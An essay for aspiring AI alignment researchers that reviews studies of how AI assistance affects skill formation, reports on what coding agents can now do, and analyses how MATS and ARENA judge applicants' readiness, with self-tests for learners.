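Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers learn a new library when an AI can do the work for them. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programs, which switch between jobs instead of finishing one before starting the next. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

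The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect of about 0.74 standard deviations. The paper reports this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily have been chance. The time limit may hide part of the speedup, because four people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to fix. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. People learned a lot about Trio from fixing some of these errors. For example, Python gives a warning when a program calls an asynchronous function and never waits for the result, and anyone who had to fix this learned a concept that was on the quiz.

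From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
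| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These 24 people averaged 51%, which implies that people without AI, who took about 23 minutes, scored about two thirds. The seven who used the assistant only as a tutor therefore learned about as much as people without AI, in about the same time. The four who handed over all the coding saved three or four minutes and learned much less. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better programmers. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

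An earlier pilot with 20 people gives some idea of what a learner can safely hand over to AI. The AI group was much faster, while people without AI struggled with ordinary Python, such as string formatting. When Shen and Tamkin added hints about this for the main study, most of the time advantage disappeared. For the programmer, the equivalent of string formatting might be installing software or formatting a graph, which teaches nothing about how models work. But the pilot's AI group also scored 1.7 standard deviations lower on the quiz, so people probably handed over more than the irrelevant parts.

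Deciding to work without AI may not be enough either. In the first pilot, 35% of people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Someone learning alone has nobody recording their screen to check that they stick to the decision.

The trial resembled a work deadline more than a course, because Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn the library for its own sake. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what either group remembered months later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which can write and run code over many steps, to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because users have to do even less. A smarter chat model would probably have made little difference, since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks.

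### Evidence from other settings

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. Those who requested help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in a person's practice went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift toward such practice went with better results without AI. The paper attributes this to qualifying rounds, which select people who use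 AI to practise more effectively over those who use it in place of practice. An AI-assisted program alone doesn't show whether the person who produced it is learning.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an older experiment, found no harm. Beginners with a code generator finished their tasks in 57% of the time taken by beginners without one, and their solutions were 1.8 times as correct. A week later, without the generator, they did at least as well as the other group. This may be because learners had to modify code by hand after writing code with the generator's help, which is close to what Shen and Tamkin's two highest scorers did voluntarily. Learners with more programming experience seemed to benefit more from the generator.

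For skills closer to alignment research, the most relevant result may be from Wiles and colleagues, as summarised by Shen and Tamkin. Consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, but could no longer do them once they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton.

### What agents can do now

Agents can take over tasks much longer than 20 minutes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat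 the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

Twenty-seven hours is more than three full working days, or nearly three weeks of evenings for the programmer, so a learner could now hand over many of Nanda's one-to-five-day mini-projects completely. Someone must still check which attempts worked, because the model fails half the time. A script can do this if the task is to make a program run faster, but no simple script can determine whether a probe has found deception or only the instruction to deceive.

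Models are weaker at tasks where someone has to judge the quality of an idea. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Judgment is improving too, though METR's Matt Putz expects the trend to remain hard to establish.

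OpenAI's experience is similarly uneven. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported company figures showing that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. An agent that can do some jobs lasting days may therefore still fail at one that takes an afternoon, and a beginner will have trouble predicting which jobs it will fail.

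### Whether beginners or experts gain more

If agents write the code, newcomers may need less programming and mathematics, or they may need more because someone has to recognise when the agent is wrong. People who hire alignment researchers mostly expect newcomers to need more. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones do. Experienced engineers notice badly designed code and tell the agent what to fix, while junior engineers often accept the output and end up with tangled programs that someone has to rewrite.

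These impressions come from a few interviews, and the models have improved a lot since. Shen and Tamkin review several earlier experiments that found the opposite. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant finished a task about 56% faster, and that novices benefited more. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with software developers and also found larger gains among the less experienced. However, Becker and colleagues found that early-2025 tools slowed expert programmers down on longer tasks.

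The disagreement may come from what people measured. A count of finished tasks rises as soon as the code works, but bad design causes trouble later, when somebody has to change the program. AI advice on open-ended work carries a similar risk. When Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya access to GPT-4 for business advice, the results improved for owners who were already doing well and got worse for those who were doing badly. The owners had to judge the advice themselves because they couldn't test it before following it, and a newcomer is in much the same position when an agent suggests their next experiment.

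METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some support for the view that human skill will matter less. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the better model nearly halved the time needed without anyone learning more mathematics. But the pilot was not designed to compare people with different levels of knowledge, so we can't tell from it how much their own skill contributed. Another limitation is that anyone could check success on this task by timing the script.

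### Which foundations are likely to last

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends memorising syntax. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because syntax errors are easy to fix with AI, and they expect low-level coding to matter less than designing whole systems. They consider concepts, code reading and debugging more important for supervising AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, likewise argues that people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes uses.

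According to the organisations that MATS Research interviewed, most technical teams currently want people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Within two to five years, the organisations expect to need fewer junior people for that work and more people with research taste who can decide what to study and direct AI systems. They still consider bootcamp-style training in machine learning important. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, though the types of researcher it described still seemed right.

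AI may automate research taste too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the AI Futures Project forecasts one sooner. If models also become good judges of research, neither debugging skill nor taste will protect a newcomer's job for long. But alignment researchers have a particular reason to keep their own judgment. They are often trying to find out whether an AI system can be trusted, and if they rely on an agent whose work they can't check, they are assuming part of what they set out to test.

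The argument for starting early is stronger if it rests on AI speeding up feedback than if it rests on foundations being obsolete. Nanda put off research taste because its feedback is so slow. If an agent can run the experiment overnight, a beginner might test ten ideas in the time one used to take, and so get much more practice at choosing them. The opposing argument is that taste depends on the skills with faster feedback, which Nanda treats as a base for it. Shen and Tamkin found that people learn one of these skills, debugging, less well when an AI removes the errors. Their quiz didn't test how people choose research questions, so their trial can't settle whether someone could develop taste without that base.

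The difference determines which prerequisites the programmer can safely postpone. They could let an agent write the PyTorch hook for the happiness exercise and ask about it afterwards, since a misplaced hook usually raises an error or has no effect. They could probably leave the chain rule until a project requires it, because a tutor can teach it in an evening. Balanced accuracy, held-out data and random-label controls are riskier to postpone. An agent may well include these checks, but only someone who already knows about them will notice when it hasn't.

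They also need to know roughly what each part of the residual stream contains, or they won't question an agent that builds the vector from the wrong tokens. A quick way to test this knowledge is to write down, before the agent runs an experiment, the result they expect and the result they would expect with random labels. Anything they can't predict is the next thing to ask the tutor about. If they can predict both results, they should have the agent run the random-label version too, then read the code themselves for both runs.

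## Signs that someone is ready to contribute

Someone who can predict how a simple experiment will turn out and tell whether an agent ran it properly knows enough to try a mini-project. Mentors expect considerably more, and employers usually expect more still. Newcomers who judge themselves by an employer's standard may put off their first experiment much longer than they need to.

### Ready for a first mini-project

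The standard for starting a mini-project can be low because nobody else relies on the result. BlueDot's threshold of basic coding is enough for a project that only involves prompting a model. For interpretability, a reasonable test is whether someone can code a small transformer and then apply a standard technique, such as a linear probe, to GPT-2 Small.

Working code alone doesn't show that a learner is ready, because they may have copied it from a tutorial or had an AI write it. One way to test whether the code is correct is to load GPT-2's published parameters into the learner's transformer and compare its outputs with those of a standard library. If the outputs differ, the code has a bug, even if it runs without an error.

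Learners can also predict some numbers before they see them. The usual loss for a language model is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so an untrained copy that rates them all about equally should have a loss of

$$-\ln\frac{1}{50{,}257} \approx 10.8.$$

If a learner removes the causal mask, which keeps the model from seeing later tokens, and then trains the model, the loss should eventually fall close to zero because the model can copy the next token instead of predicting it. A learner who would mistake that loss for good performance would benefit from studying a little longer. Aspiring theorists can test themselves in a similar way by dropping one assumption from a published proof and finding the step that fails.

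These tests show that someone can use known tools on problems with known answers, but not how they cope with a confusing result or a week of no progress. The easiest way to find that out is to try a project, with no need to take a bootcamp first. Before their course this summer, people admitted to ARENA rated their confidence in building a one-layer transformer at only 6.6 out of 10.

### Ready for a mentored project

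A mentor can supply the research question and point out mistakes, but often meets the newcomer only once a week. Between meetings, the newcomer has to run experiments, fix them when they break and notice when a result looks wrong. Replicating a published result tests these skills, especially when the newcomer's numbers don't match the published ones.

Suppose a paper reports that a probe detects false statements with 88% accuracy, and a learner trying to reproduce the result gets 74%. A learner who is ready for a mentor looks for the cause of the gap instead of changing settings until one happens to give 88%. They list what might differ, such as the layer, the token or the data split, and change one thing at a time. They might find that the original code put reworded versions of the same statement in both the training and the test data, and that doing the same raises their own score to 87%.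 This explains the gap and gives them good reason to think the published figure is too high.

Finishing a small project of their own and writing it up honestly is weak evidence that someone can choose a research question. A replication doesn't test this, because someone else already chose the question. The write-up should show which baseline they used, how many variants they tried and what failed. Neel Nanda thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of people who make their results look better than they are. But a write-up doesn't reveal how much help its author had or how long the work took.

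### What ARENA and MATS measure

ARENA selects people mainly on how likely they are to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and on technical aptitude, especially in Python. For its eighth cohort, it gave applicants a coding test and then interviewed some of them. Applicants didn't need to be fluent in PyTorch, and participants rated their PyTorch ability 4.3 out of 10 before the course, but ARENA doesn't consider itself a true entry-level programme.

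MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants. It tells applicants that mentors look for evidence that a person can learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results. Publications, blog posts and open-source projects all count.

For its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. On the empirical track, a language model graded applicants' materials, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

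$$\text{total} = 0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

$$T = 0.50\,E + 0.30\,W + 0.20\,M$$

The total covers research skills, technical execution (35%) and soft skills. Technical execution consists of machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Mathematics makes up 20% of technical execution, or 7% of the total.

The following example uses two invented applicants to show what this means for someone deciding how to prepare. It scores them out of 10 because that is easier to follow than the real total, which runs from 0 to 4.

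| | Research | ML engineering | Software | Mathematics | Soft skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 7% | 15% | |
| Studier | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Project-doer | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6.9 |

The studier leads by 2.3 points in technical execution (7.9 against 5.6), which adds 0.8 to their total, but the project-doer leads by four points in research skills, which adds 2.0 to theirs. Raising the project-doer's mathematics score from 4 to a perfect 10 would add only 0.42, less than one more point in research skills would add.

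MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was more distant. (A stream is a research group led by one or more mentors.) If all the project-doer's research was in a distant area, their 8 would count as 4.8 and their total would fall to 5.3. They would then rank below the studier if the studier's small amount of research was directly relevant.

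This matters a lot to people changing fields. A physicist with a research score of 9 from distant work would receive credit for 5.4. If an alignment project moved their experience into the adjacent category, that credit would rise to about 7.7 and their total would rise by 1.1, which is more than the 0.7 that a perfect mathematics score could add. However, one small project might not be enough to change the category.

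MATS chose the weights by judgment. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares them with weights fitted to mentors' choices among 480 applicants who had passed the cutoff, 65 of whom had been ranked by at least one stream. The fitted weights were 57% for research, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and zero for machine learning engineering. With these weights, the project-doer would still score higher than the studier, at 6.7 against 5.7, but raising the project-doer's mathematics to 10 would now add 1.4 to their overall score.

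The machine learning engineering score may have a weight of zero because it overlaps so much with the software and mathematics scores that it adds little once they are known, so the zero doesn't mean that mentors had no use for the skill. The fitted weights also predicted mentors' choices only slightly better than the original weights, and the improvement could be due to chance.

What mentors value also varies by research area, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* Mentors in interpretability streams gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors in streams on overseeing models and limiting the harm those models could do cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The studier would therefore have a better chance in interpretability than the 7% suggests.

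All these figures come from the unsigned May 2026 analysis that also contains MATS's alumni survey. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* credits someone called Sanyu with regrading old applications, and MATS lists a Sanyu on its staff who runs the application process, which is another sign that someone at MATS wrote the analysis. Another part refers to a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI probably did some of the work. The analysis lists no outside reviewer, and its text and tables are sometimes inconsistent.

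### Whether the scores predict good work

The total did predict which applicants mentors would rank. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that when every ranked applicant was paired with every unranked one, the ranked applicant had the higher total in 82% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Much of this difference arose because MATS had already used the total to decide which applications mentors would see. Among applicants who passed that cutoff, the figure was 68%.

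Many streams also tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of the people in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. Test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the total score for the graded materials, so the test measured something those materials had missed. However, mentors apparently knew the test results when they ranked applicants, which would explain some of the connection between the two.

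Applicants to three earlier MATS cohorts took the same commercial coding test, from CodeSignal. Higher scores made admission clearly more likely, but admission is different from doing good research, which the analysis measures using mentors' later ratings of the fellows. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between test scores and those ratings. It recommends that MATS drop the test from its scoring or give it less weight.

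That advice may be too strong, because the correlations cover only people who got in. Suppose a programme admits anyone who is excellent at either coding or research. The weaker coders who get in will be excellent researchers, so their mentors will rate them highly. Coding ability could then appear useless among the fellows even if it helps everyone who has it. MATS still gives applicants to the empirical track a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

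Other information from the applications did somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* states that this information explained less than 25% of the variance in mentors' ratings, but its table gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts. Even these figures are probably too high, because a formula fitted to a few dozen people will partly fit chance patterns, just as the probe fitted random labels. In the cohort with 8%, five random numbers for each of the 57 fellows would have explained about 9% on average.

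The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors scored fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four scores rose and fell together. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream in the tenth cohort and gave applicants a five-hour research engineering test designed without MATS's rubric. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between MATS's total score and the test scores of 87 applicants, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. These applicants had already passed several rounds, so they differed less than applicants in general, and the total may still separate beginners from experts. But small differences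 in it probably mean very little, and someone who narrowly misses the cutoff has learned almost nothing about their ability.

Past publications were the most consistent signal. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that the reviewers' rating of an applicant's publication record was the strongest predictor of whether they would publish after MATS in both the eighth and ninth cohorts. The samples were only 21 and 87 people. Someone may also keep publishing because they have time, collaborators and a topic that produces papers quickly, rather than because their research is especially good.

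### Ready to be hired or to lead

After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what the fellows they had evaluated could achieve within a year. The mentors estimated that 77% could write a top conference paper, that safety teams might hire 41%, and that 16% were ready to start their own organisation. These are guesses, but they suggest that many people who can do good research under supervision aren't yet ready for a job in the field.

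Employers have trouble telling who is ready to contribute. In interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025, organisations said they want people who need little supervision because few senior researchers have time to provide it. Three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only with close guidance. Some organisations wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

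Employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. An ordinary academic reference carries little weight because professors tend to praise all their students.

Nanda, writing in September 2025, likewise finds most references useless unless he knows and trusts their author, but he puts more emphasis on public work. Hiring managers need hard-to-fake evidence because they have little information and every applicant is trying to look good. He thinks that if someone's published research is good enough, interviews may only need to rule out serious problems and confirm that the person can code and run experiments. Public work is also the better place for a newcomer without contacts to start, because they can publish something this month and it may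 help them find the mentor who later recommends them.

Some jobs require experience that is hard for a newcomer to get alone. According to MATS Research, frontier companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. An engineer doing the product work has to, for example, reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, who have years of industry experience. The programmer's day job may be better preparation for this work than another research project.

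People can look for signs of independence in their own work before an employer does:

- They have stopped a project because of the evidence, without a mentor telling them to.
- Someone else has accepted their changes to a large codebase. This shows that they can work with other people's code, but not that they can choose a research question.
- Another researcher has taken up a question they proposed. One such question could be luck.
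- They have written down which of several projects they expect to succeed, and were mostly right six months later. This is the most direct test of research taste, but it is slow, and a handful of projects is a small sample.

Someone who wants to lead research must also be able to help others finish their projects. They could start by supervising one person's replication. If that person has to ask every day what to do, the supervisor may have chosen a task that was too hard or explained it badly.

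### Who has time to produce these signals

Judging readiness by public work favours people with free time. The workshop paper that took one developer most of a year of part-time work would take someone without a job about 11 weeks. Judging by public work also favours topics that produce results quickly. A theorist may have nothing to publish for a year, and an engineer who tests models inside a company may not be allowed to describe the work. The most useful references for getting into MATS were from AI safety organisations, and this favours people who already have contacts in the field.

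Selectors can reply that they have other ways to find good people. MATS says it welcomes talented applicants whom the usual routes may overlook, especially if they reason well and show research potential. All its applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test that requires no special preparation. Even a five-hour coding test takes much less time than writing a paper. Fellows in the summer 2027 programme will receive a $19,200 stipend and free housing, and MATS lists several funders that support independent projects.

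Some evidence suggests that these other routes find people the main score would miss. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 applicants whom MATS advanced because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of everyone at that stage, though 14 people are too few to be sure the difference was real. Another 14 had trained with Nanda, who runs a separate selection process, and had not passed MATS's. Mentors, possibly including Nanda, ranked eight of them.

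These replies don't fully answer the objection. Past publications predicted later ones better than anything else in the applications, so programmes have a reason to keep rewarding people who had the time to publish. A stipend helps only those who get in, and funders usually want to see some earlier work too. Someone with little time should probably spend it on a small replication that clearly explains any mismatch with the original results, because a selector can check that in a few minutes.

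### Misleading signs

Completed courses are weak evidence that someone is ready. When MATS used a language model to grade applications, the model sorted each skill into "familiar", "applied" or "expert". A skill counted as familiar if the applicant had encountered it but showed no sign of having used it. Even a long list of applied skills may be weak evidence. The numbers of skills in each category explained only about 5–6% of the variance in mentors' ratings of earlier fellows, hardly more than three random numbers would have.

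A more useful test of readiness than counting the papers someone has read is whether they can read a paper's question, stop before the methods and design an experiment to answer it. Comparing their design with the paper's shows whether they missed the main control and need to learn why it matters. If they included a control that the paper lacks, running that experiment may be a project for them.

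Feeling unready is also an unreliable sign. ARENA's eighth cohort was its most academically senior and came from its largest pool of applicants, but before the course its members rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning and evaluations than the previous cohort did. ARENA thinks this was because many were doctoral students from outside AI safety who were especially aware of what they didn't know. They may also have known less about those subjects. Either way, they had passed the coding test and the interview, and all but one finished the course.

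Feeling ready can be just as misleading, particularly after working with AI. MATS concluded that 24 of the people who took its research-taste test had cheated by using AI. They averaged 64.2 points, close to the top tier's 64.4, but mentors ranked only three of them. MATS's *Winter 2026* warns that applicants who use language models may be disqualified. Learners who have an agent write their replication break no rule, but they could deceive themselves about their own ability. They can check what they understand by closing the chat window and explaining to someone else why each control is there.

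Rejection doesn't reliably show that someone is unready, since MATS turns down at least 93% of applicants and its scores are noisy. MATS doesn't hold earlier applications against anyone, and it regularly accepts people who have applied many times. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026.
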